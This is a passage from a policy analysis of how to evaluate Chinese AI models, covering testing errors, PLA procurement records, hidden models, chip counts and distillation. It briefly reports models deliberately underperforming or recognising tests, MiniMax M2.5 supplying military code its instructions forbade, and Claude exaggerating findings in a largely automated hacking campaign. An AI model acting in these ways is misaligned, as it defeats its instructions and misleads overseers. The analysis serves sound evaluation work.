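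The committees also worry that companies can adapt and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from. CrowdStrike's results give this some support. The company tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The same biases were often stronger in that model. A tester who knew only that it was based on Llama might not think to try Chinese political subjects.

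Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include evaluating Chinese models systematically. If the committees' fifth finding is correct, more of the usual benchmarks won't be enough. Testers would need many repetitions, matched prompts that differ in one detail, and a list of likely triggers.

### Errors that flatter a rival and errors that don't

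A rival's model looks weaker than it is when testers fail to draw out its full abilities, when hosting is faulty, when testers mistake refusals for inability, or when the model deliberately underperforms. It looks stronger than it is when its training data contains test questions, when it answers from memory, or when its developers choose the benchmarks. Conditional flaws like those CrowdStrike found have neither effect. They matter to users, but they are almost no evidence of how good a model China could build.

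Errors that raise scores and errors that lower them tend to affect different tests, so they are unlikely to cancel out. Contamination inflates scores mostly on public sets of questions, where a remembered answer is enough. Poor elicitation lowers scores mostly on long tasks, where the scaffold and the budget matter most. Tests may therefore make a Chinese model look too close to the frontier in school mathematics and too far from it in network attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's uneven results fit this pattern, though a real difference in its skills would produce the same pattern.

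Tests of American models are subject to the same errors. These errors distort a measured lag when they affect one side more than the other, for example because testers know American models better. CAISI used private benchmarks to limit the advantage from contamination, but it has no equally simple protection against unequal elicitation.

### What testers gain from the weights

Holding a model's weights gives testers a fixed copy of it and helps them find out where a behaviour comes from. When CrowdStrike ran the weights of DeepSeek's R1 directly, the model planned a program for Falun Gong and then refused to write it. The refusal could not have come from a filter on DeepSeek's service, a possibility the researchers could not have ruled out if they had tested the model only through that service.

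R1's reasoning was also visible, and a model's reasoning can include information that its answer leaves out. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5 wrote that its instructions forbade military work, then supplied the requested air-defence code anyway. The code called six software packages that did not exist. Someone who read only the answer would have seen poor code without learning that the model had considered refusing. But the reasoning is also text generated by the model, and it doesn't necessarily show what caused the answer.

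Scher and Thiergart argue that effective evaluations may need further training or access to a model's internals. Further training can bring out a skill that prompting doesn't, but it may also teach the model that skill. If a few dozen examples are enough to make a model good at a task, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs months of training, the result reflects the training more than the model as released. This distinction may not matter to a government that wants to know what an enemy could do with the weights. Even so, a failed attempt shows only that this training did not work with the data the testers had.

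Testers can inspect a model's internal activity by recording the numbers that pass through it as it works on a prompt. They can compare these records for two prompts that differ only in the word "Tibet", and look for signs that the model treats them differently even when both answers look fine. They can also use these comparisons to look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test. But two different prompts will always produce some difference in the records, so testers still have to work out what a difference means. They also have to guess which prompts to compare, and failing to find a suspicious pattern doesn't prove that none exists.

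Testers also cannot tell from published weights which model a foreign ministry is running. A Chinese developer could publish one version and supply the state with another that has had extra training. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check that two models are the same, in which a secure part of a chip computes a digital fingerprint of the weights and code and signs it. In 2024 they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government, and the method would also need China's cooperation. Without that cooperation, even testers who fully understood the published model would need other evidence of what Chinese officials and soldiers use.

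## Zhipu, DeepSeek and the Chinese military: evidence of how models are used

Purchasing notices, patents and leaked documents give some idea of which models China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want and how they hope to use them. Since 2025, journalists, think tanks and two congressional committees have searched such records for the names of Chinese models and found many plans but few working systems.

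### Between a score and a military capability

A model can do well on a benchmark and still be of little use to an army. Suppose analysts use one to search 10,000 satellite images for missile launchers, and only ten images contain any. The model flags 95 per cent of the images that show a launcher and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

0.95 × 10 ≈ 9.5 correct alarms

0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 false alarms

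Only about one alarm in 22 is genuine. The model still helps analysts a great deal, because they have about 210 images to check instead of 10,000. But a weapon that fired at every alarm would nearly always hit the wrong thing. The model may also do worse on the PLA's own images, which outside testers don't have, than on the test images.

*Red Lines*, a study for the think tank CNAS (Remler, 2026), describes several other obstacles. Large models need too much energy for the hardware that fits on a weapon, and a model in a distant data centre responds too slowly to guide one. Jamming and damaged sensors corrupt the information a model receives. Even in a headquarters, a model has to work with old software, and commanders have to learn when to trust it and decide who is accountable for its mistakes. Remler regards these as engineering and bureaucratic problems that the PLA can eventually solve.

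Running a large model at the point of use is difficult. GLM-5.2 takes up about 750 gigabytes, so it would need at least ten of Nvidia's A100 chips, which hold up to 80 gigabytes each. Those would fit in a headquarters but not in a small drone. A vehicle could consult a remote model instead, but at 50 kilometres an hour it would travel about 42 metres while waiting three seconds for an answer. Developers can make smaller versions of their models, and Remler thinks these could plausibly run on military hardware above the level of individual weapons. But CAISI and UK AISI tested the large models, so their scores are weak evidence of how a version small enough for a vehicle would perform.

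Remler therefore expects the earliest uses to be desk work, such as combining intelligence reports, drawing up target lists, tracking supplies and assessing damage. The American military reportedly used Claude this way in Iran in 2026, to help with targeting for strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Remler also cites two software benchmarks to argue that Chinese models are already useful to the PLA. On one, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56 per cent, against 54 for GPT-5.2 and 65 for Opus 4.6. This is reasonable evidence that GLM-5 could help military programmers, but weaker evidence that it could help intelligence analysts, because the benchmark doesn't require a model to weigh conflicting reports or deal with an enemy trying to mislead it.

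The supply of chips limits how many copies of a model the PLA can run. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says the PLA is seeking Nvidia's chips because Huawei's and Cambricon's are inferior, according to Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026). A spokesman for Nvidia, which has an interest in selling more chips to China, told Reuters in 2025 that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Both claims could be true, because running a finished model for a few headquarters takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

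### Degrees of military use

News reports often say that the PLA "uses" DeepSeek, which can mean anything from a patent application to an attack. It helps to sort the records by how close they come to actual use:

| Type of evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper or patent | Someone has proposed a use or tried it in a laboratory | Whether the armed forces want it |
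| Procurement notice | A military unit wants it | Whether anyone can supply it |
| Contract | A supplier has agreed to provide it | Whether it arrived and works |
| Fielded system | Personnel have it available for their work | How often they use it, and how well it performs |
| Observed operation | Someone used it on a real mission | How much the model contributed |

### Papers and patents

In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters found that Beihang University, which does military aviation research, had applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with other drones and light aircraft. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products had been built, and warned that patents don't necessarily describe working technology.

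The most striking claim came from Xi'an Technological University. Its researchers said a system powered by DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. The system would have to assess about 208 scenarios a second, and if DeepSeek wrote even 500 tokens on each, it would need to produce

208 × 500 ≈ 104,000 tokens per second

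That is about 900 times the speed that Z.ai assumed for a single copy of GLM-5.3. A large data centre could reach that speed, but it is more likely that ordinary simulation software did most of the calculation and DeepSeek set up the scenarios or summarised the results. The researchers' claim is also only about speed, and assessing 10,000 scenarios quickly is of little use to a planner if the assessments are poor.

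*Artificial Eyes*, a study by the American security company Recorded Future, describes a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence research institute proposed training a military language model on intelligence from human sources, intercepted signals, maps and public material. The application doesn't show that the institute built the model. If it did, the model could be much better at intelligence work than any model CAISI has downloaded.

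### Notices and contracts

A procurement notice is better evidence of military interest, because a unit has to decide what it needs. The House committees' report of 20 November 2026 cites several that name commercial models, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes:

| Date | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Work on a military office network |
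| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range |

The May document is a request for comments, which comes before a tender. The July notice for the cyber range is the most relevant to the tests by CAISI and UK AISI, which used similar simulated networks. But a range is for practice, and defenders also need a capable opponent to train against.

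The choice of DeepSeek for the range is a little surprising, because GLM-5.2 had come out on 16 June and got further than DeepSeek V4 Pro in UK AISI's simulated network attack. The PLA unit may have written its requirements before that release, or it may have cared more about having staff and software that already worked with DeepSeek. Either way, a ranking of the best Chinese models doesn't show which ones the PLA will buy.

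DeepSeek's dominance may also be fading. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, but three of the four 2026 documents in the table also mention Qwen. Both samples are small, and different people selected them, so the change may not be real. If it is, a setback at one company would matter less to the PLA.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found more notices than Reuters did. It counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so if "dozens" means 50, roughly one notice in 90,000 named DeepSeek. That fraction is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek is everywhere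 in the PLA, but it is a poor measure of importance, because one notice might cover equipment for a whole headquarters and another a single server.

The largest study, *China's Military AI Wish List* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. That period ended just before DeepSeek released R1, so the study mainly shows what the PLA wants from AI in general. The requests cover unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Much of this work calls for specialised systems that recognise images or steer vehicles. Tests of a language model's coding or hacking skills can't measure those systems.

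There is less evidence about contracts. Remler reports that in CSET's data, 70 per cent of the entities that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024 were new kinds of supplier that reported no state ownership. The PLA is therefore buying AI from commercial companies, but these don't necessarily include the developers of the models. The State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. That may be true, but a tender that names DeepSeek is not evidence for it, because any supplier can download DeepSeek's weights for free, install them on a server and sell the result to the PLA.

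A tender may also never lead to a purchase. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, and Reuters couldn't find out whether anyone had supplied them. CSET recommends continuing to monitor such records for early signs that systems are in operation. Follow-up orders for maintenance, training or more servers would be better signs than another tender for the same thing.

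The public records are also incomplete, and the most sensitive projects are the least likely to appear in them. Suppose the PLA has ten secret projects that use a language model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a public notice. The chance that none appears is

(1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 0.35

So about a third of the time, researchers would find nothing. If they find no tenders for AI-guided missiles, the PLA may not be building them, or it may be buying the parts in secret.

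### Systems in service

FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a March 2025 South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles and was studying whether they could help in combat. Later that year the Jamestown Foundation reported that some pilot projects were under way. Both accounts suggest that the PLA is using the models, mostly away from the battlefield, but neither shows how well the systems work.

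The best-known piece of hardware is the P60, a military vehicle that the state-owned arms company Norinco unveiled in February 2025. Reuters reports that DeepSeek powered it and that it could carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Large language models usually respond too slowly to steer at that speed, so DeepSeek may well have handled instructions or route planning while other software drove. The unveiling does not show that the P60 is in service, and Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions.

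Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, provide stronger evidence that a model was used, in this case for propaganda. Remler reports that GoLaxy used a DeepSeek-powered system to build psychological profiles, create artificial personas and run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its clients included PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. The documents link a model, a supplier and a named military customer, which few of the public records do. However, a company may exaggerate its success in internal documents, and a client list alone doesn't show which campaigns the unit paid for.

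### Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force

Annex A of the House committees' report is about Zhipu, the developer now known as Z.ai. The annex's main allegation, according to IANS, is that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but do not say what the visitors discussed.

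The committees kept this allegation separate from the procurement records, and IANS mentions no document that supports it, so outsiders can't check it as they could a tender. In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" usually means the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated for a firmer judgement. The annex is evidence that the bureau and Zhipu were in contact, but not that the bureau used a model, so it is weaker than every type of evidence in the table of military uses.

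The timing is suggestive, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and its new hacking skills on 14 August. But the visitors could have come to buy the model, inspect it or discuss something else. They didn't need Zhipu's help to run GLM-5.3 once the company had published the weights. A relationship with Zhipu would give the bureau a real advantage only if the company provided something other users can't download, such as an unreleased model or engineers to train one on military data.

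The House Homeland Security Committee also lists a classified annex in the report's table of contents. The annex may or may not contain better evidence about Zhipu, and it can't support the public allegation until the committees release it.

IANS quotes no response from Zhipu to the annex. The United States had earlier restricted the company's access to American technology, in January 2025, on the grounds that it had helped the Chinese military with AI research, and Zhipu said the decision "lacked factual basis", according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*.

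The same article reports that four of Z.ai's founders worked between 2018 and 2021 on a research project to analyse social media and map connections between people. One of its funders was an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has since accused of having "very strong ties" to China's main civilian spy agency. It isn't clear what the founders knew about those ties, and MI5's alert didn't mention Z.ai. The project was worth only 2.94 million yuan and began before the company existed. This history shows that the founders once worked on a subject of interest to spies, but it doesn't show who uses GLM now.

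Chinese law may matter more than any of these contacts. Remler points out that since 2021 Chinese organisations have had to report software flaws to the government before making them public. If Zhipu uses GLM-5.3 to find flaws in a foreign browser, officials should learn of them early, even if no one from the 1st Bureau visits the company.

### Operations with Chinese and American models

The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, but they described a criminal or hostile operation by an unnamed attacker. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins show that a Chinese model can contribute to real attacks, but not that the Chinese state was responsible.

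The best-known espionage case linked to the Chinese state involved an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was state-sponsored had used its model Claude to run a hacking campaign with little human involvement. Remler describes the group as a "likely Chinese threat actor" and the campaign as almost fully automated.

Some security researchers doubted that account, complaining that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that would let others confirm it. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work, so "almost fully automated" makes the attack sound more impressive than it was. The company also had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and that its monitoring worked. These are good reasons to be cautious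 about how much Claude did on its own, but they cast less doubt on the simpler claim that Chinese hackers had access to it.

That simpler claim still shows that a state's hackers aren't limited to its own country's models. In CAISI's tests that autumn, Opus 4 was far better than DeepSeek V3.1 at writing working attacks, so a Chinese group with a Claude account could have had a much better tool than DeepSeek's score suggested. Recorded Future also judged that the PLA had very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI, among others, for intelligence work.

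Remler draws another lesson from the Claude case, that a similar campaign with a downloaded Chinese model would be harder to stop because no company could cut it off. It would also be harder to detect, and this makes the public record of operations misleading. Suppose Chinese groups carry out 80 operations with downloaded models and 20 with American services. If investigators notice the use of AI in 5 per cent of the former and 50 per cent of the latter, they will report

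0.05 × 80 = 4 operations with downloaded models

0.50 × 20 = 10 operations with American services

In this hypothetical example, readers would conclude that Chinese hackers mostly use American models, even though four-fifths of the operations used downloaded ones. The same bias exists in practice. OpenAI also found Chinese influence operations by monitoring its own service, including one against Japan's prime minister planned by a user whose account was linked to Chinese law enforcement.

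### Cyber and biological risks in *Red Lines*

In *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, Remler expected AI to help the PLA most in cyber campaigns in the near future. At the time, Chinese models could assist with individual stages of an attack but needed human guidance for complicated ones, a limitation he expected them to overcome sometime in 2026. His prediction has largely proved correct. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack in July, and GLM-5.3 was writing full browser exploits by September.

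Remler is less convincing on safeguards. He writes that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Opus 4.5 despite matching their technical abilities. But in his own chart of scores on the Cybench hacking puzzles, Opus 4.5 sets a new American record by beating GPT-5, which was already far ahead of DeepSeek's models.

Remler considers biological risks more speculative. R1 scored 38.6 per cent on the text questions in a test of practical virology, on which humans averaged 22.6 per cent. He concedes that this may not matter much to a government that already employs good scientists. A written test also doesn't show whether the model would help anyone complete an experiment. Remler notes American concerns about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but he cites no patent, tender or operation that links a language model to a Chinese weapons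 programme.

Remler's evidence on refusals is more relevant to terrorists and small states. When Chinese developers moved to reasoning models, the share of harmful biology questions refused on one benchmark fell from 96 to 7 per cent for ByteDance's models and from 98 to 6 per cent for Tencent's. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the fall. Remler suspects the developers were trying to improve their published scores, though they may simply have learned of the problem from the benchmarks and fixed it.

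Remler argues that governments should ask what Chinese models can do and worry less about how far they trail American ones. This is surely right for military uses.

### Building tests from observed uses

The procurement records could help testers choose more realistic tasks. In its May 2026 document, the PLA asks for models that can write software and build agents on a network without internet access. CAISI could run the same four model families on an isolated network, with Huawei chips if it can get them, and give the models Chinese-language documents and old databases to work with. Comparing the results with ordinary benchmark scores would show how well the models keep their performance under those conditions.

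Testers could measure how much DeepSeek helps people on the cyber range by giving two groups of moderately skilled operators the same practice network, but only one group the model. If the model raised the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, testers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, so such a trial costs far more than running a benchmark.

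Testers could use past events with known outcomes to assess how well a model does intelligence work. They would give the model a mix of true, false and contradictory reports, and cut off some sources partway through to imitate jamming. They would then count the events it missed and its false alarms, and record how long a human analyst took to check its work. The same method could test the Xi'an researchers' claim by checking whether the model both assesses plans quickly and picks good ones.

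Uses that appear in several notices or in a working system deserve more of the testers' time than an idea in a single patent. Tasks drawn only from public records would still miss whatever the PLA keeps secret. Remler proposes that the Energy Department run a classified programme of adversarial testing, which could also draw on intelligence about how the PLA uses models. Even testers doing unclassified work might want to keep some tasks private, because publishing them would show the PLA which of its notices foreigners find most useful, and the PLA could then stop posting such notices.

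## Unpublished models: what intelligence collection, computing estimates and domestic models can add

CAISI and UK AISI have published results only for Chinese models that outsiders could already use. A Chinese company, a ministry or the military might be using a better model internally, which would add to China's strength without changing any published score. Governments can estimate what such a model could do by collecting intelligence, working out how much training China's chips allow, or using American models to forecast Chinese ones.

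### How much developers hold back

American companies have held back some of their strongest models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable on 1 July, and Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* explains that the company made Fable to bring some of Mythos's abilities to the public. OpenAI also kept a mathematics model from general release.

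If Chinese officials had judged American cyber ability in June from released models alone, they would have underestimated it in one kind of work. In CAISI's July results, the unreleased Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5, the best released model in the comparison, scored 41 per cent. That difference is about 116 points on CAISI's ability scale, or roughly two months of American progress at that spring's pace. On CAISI's hacking challenges, the officials would have missed nothing, because GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview. A single figure for "the American lead" would not have shown this difference between tasks.

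Those officials at least knew that Mythos Preview existed. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, focuses more on models that companies have not announced, such as future releases still in testing and specialised models that help with AI research. It warns that Chinese hackers could learn more about these models than American security officials know. Theft would also undermine any estimate of China's undisclosed capabilities, because a stolen American model would immediately close the gap with the United States without changing the results of tests on Chinese releases.

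The time that each side keeps its models before release affects the lag. Let *L* be the measured lag between released models of equal ability, and *h* the time between finishing a model and releasing it. The lag between finished models is

*L* + *h*(US) − *h*(China)

If American companies release their models three months after building them and Chinese companies release theirs after two weeks, a measured lag of six months means a real lag of eight and a half months. But if a secret Chinese project has its models six months before any Chinese company releases equivalent ones, the real lag is only three months. ChinaTalk's suggestion of adding two months to the measured lag assumes that American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models.

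What outsiders know of Chinese practice mostly supports that assumption. The developers of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro released the weights, or promised to, 11 days after announcing each model, but that interval doesn't show how long they had been using the models themselves. Alibaba has also become less open. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service, where outsiders can still test it. There is much less evidence about military models, beyond the patent application that Recorded Future found.

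### What intelligence collection can reveal

Scher and Thiergart's study is about verification between countries that have signed a treaty, but several of its methods need no cooperation from the other side. Spies, leaks, whistleblowers and intercepted messages can reveal that a secret model exists and roughly how good it is. A large project also costs a great deal, so purchases of chips and other equipment may leave a financial trail. Only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI or chip work, so it is feasible to track where they go.

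Scher and Thiergart also suggest looking for the effects of a powerful model. A state that has one will probably want to use it in its economy or armed forces, and some of those uses would be visible. They name two that may not be visible, AI development and cyber operations, which are also among the uses that matter most to a rival.

Another approach is to look for the data centres themselves. Satellites can photograph construction, and infrared images may show the steady temperature of a site whose chips run day and night. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and they cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts as other possible clues, but warns that a well-hidden site with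 strong security would be hard to find with these methods.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training centre with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could in principle operate under the sea. The builders would need ships to lay cables and would struggle to repair the chips. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to hide, because equipment could arrive in normal deliveries and nobody would notice the staff.

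How much it means to find nothing depends on how likely collectors were to find a project if it existed. Suppose analysts start with a 20 per cent belief that China has a secret frontier model. If they had an even chance of detecting it and find nothing, their belief should fall to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

With a 90 per cent chance of detection, it would fall to about 2 per cent. A lack of evidence is therefore fairly reassuring about a huge new data centre, but much less so about a small team training an existing model further.

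In July 2026 the White House showed some of what American intelligence collection can find. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that science adviser Michael Kratsios cited government information about Kimi K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, and had used similar hardware in Thailand. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, and no test of the model could have revealed the servers. But Kratsios did not publish his evidence, so outsiders can't judge how good his sources are.

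### Whether inspectors see the best model

If China agreed to show its models to foreign inspectors, the inspectors would need to know that they were seeing the right ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing digital fingerprints and keeping a tamper-resistant record of every change to a model. Such a record could show that one model is a slightly altered version of another, which is useful because developers often change a model between outside testing and release.

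Neither method can rule out that a better model exists elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart again suggest using national intelligence, here to look for signs that the other country is using "far more capable models" than the one it has shown.

Their warning about under-elicitation still applies under a treaty, and also to a government that steals a foreign model and tests it in secret. That government has the right weights, but possibly not the tools, prompts or data that the owner uses with them. If the model performs poorly in its tests, the government may wrongly conclude that the owner is hiding a stronger one, or that there is little to worry about.

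### From chips to training runs

A country's stock of chips limits how large a model it could have trained in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to particular owners. Locating the chips is much harder. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total, although the search was limited to big, visible sites.

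Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites cannot reliably detect sites smaller than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. If the untraced Chinese chips were as powerful as H100s, 1 per cent of them would be enough for a secret project of that size.

The next step is to ask what a cluster of that size could train. DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million for V3, its model of late 2024, gives a starting point. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that money buys 2.8 million chip-hours. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete that run and one a hundred times larger, if they were equally efficient:

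| Size of training run | 750 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million chip-hours | 156 days | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 280 million chip-hours | 43 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |

A cluster of about the smallest size that satellites can detect could repeat the V3 run in under two weeks, but would need years for the larger run. With 100,000 chips, the larger run would take about four months, and the site would use around 130 megawatts. That much power is harder to hide, although Scher and Thiergart note that military nuclear reactors can produce it away from the public grid. Chip counts are therefore more useful for ruling out the largest secret training runs than for ruling out secret models in general.

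The calculation becomes less certain when developers split training between sites. Scher and Thiergart expect many small data centres to be able to work as one, which is partly why they would rather track chips than search for buildings. Chip counts also need a common unit, because chips differ in speed. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion operations a second in a low-precision format, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the work. On those figures, an analyst who counted the two chips as equal would be wrong by a factor of about 17 to 25.

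More efficient training makes it even harder to infer a model's ability from the number of chips. If a better method needs a third of the computing for the same result, the larger run takes 10,000 chips about 13 months instead of more than three years. An analyst could therefore estimate the number of chips correctly and still badly misjudge the model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks, the search for hidden computing will fail before inspections or chip tracking do.

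Some of the most important training uses little computing. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training an existing base model further. A state could do the same with published weights and its own data, and an estimate based on large pretraining runs would miss it.

### The delayed releases of November 2026

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are another source of computing that is hard to count. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for rentals above the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Within a week, Reuters reported delays at two developers in an article that The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

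Reuters' unnamed sources said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November. The new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expected that interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. One source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

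These reports are a form of intelligence collection, because they describe models that no tester has seen, including the approximate size of one. They also suggest that rented chips matter a great deal to Moonshot, and that a count of chips inside China would have understated what the company could train. But the sources are anonymous, and companies that want looser export controls have a reason to stress the damage.

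A late release doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of chips, because other causes look the same from outside. One of Reuters' sources blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on better American protection against distillation, and the model was already behind schedule when the rule took effect. Training can also go wrong. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). In principle, a company might also finish a model and not release it, or lend its chips to a state project.

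In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on its existing model with 750 billion weights. The Business Times reports Z.ai's claim that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights. If this is true, Z.ai found a way to do without about two-thirds of the weights or more, just as its larger model ran into trouble. The saving in computing may be smaller, since a design can use each weight several times. Until outsiders test GLM-5.4, the claim is mainly a reason not to treat the delay of GLM-5.5 as a measure of how far China has fallen behind.

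Chinese companies also differ in how exposed they are to US limits on overseas computing. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built from its chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether those systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the supply of Nvidia chips will be a much poorer guide to what China can train.

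### American models as a forecast

If Chinese models trail American ones by a steady interval, a government can learn what China will have later by testing the best American model today. UK AISI's July study put the lag in cyber work at four to seven months. Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so by that estimate an open-weight model should have matched it between August and November.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In Anthropic's tests it wrote full exploits on ExploitBench about as often as Mythos Preview, so the forecast appears to have come true in its first month. CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed American models by four months in cyber work also gives the forecast some support.

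This is still weak confirmation, because the forecast covered four months. Someone who knew nothing about the lag, and thought a match equally likely in any of the 12 months after April, would have given August to November a one-in-three chance. Even if the lag had made a match in those months certain, seeing one should only triple the odds in favour of the lag over the assumption that all 12 months were equally likely.

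ExploitBench also covers only flaws in one browser engine, so GLM-5.3 may not have caught up in other areas. The model failed 10 of Irregular's 13 chained attack scenarios. In July the commentator scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index of general ability until March 2027, four months after the forecast window for cyber skills ends. Both forecasts could be right because they concern different abilities.

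UK AISI also measured the lag between models on general release, and Mythos Preview was not generally released. Counting from the day a restricted model was announced, or from the day its developer finished it, shifts the dates of the window.

In a fairer trial, forecasters would name in advance the American model, the tests and the number of months, and do so for several models. Meanwhile, officials could use the forecast to plan when defenders need to be ready. It would be unwise to treat it as the earliest date China could have a comparable model, because it is an estimate of when a Chinese company will release one, and a secret project could have one sooner.

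### Distillation and where the ability comes from

The forecast also depends on why Chinese models keep pace. If their developers learn directly from American models, a practice called distillation, each American release helps to produce the Chinese model that later matches it. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from CAISI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

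The agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and sent requests through resellers called "transfer stations" to get round regional bans. When an American company blocked one route, the Chinese companies' software switched to another. The advisory names the models each company allegedly used. For example, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, around the time it released GLM-5.2.

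The NSA, CISA and FBI do not publish the records behind these claims, and one detail is wrong or at least badly worded. They say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but not for the original R1.

The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged it without directing it. Neither claim means that the state has a secret model.

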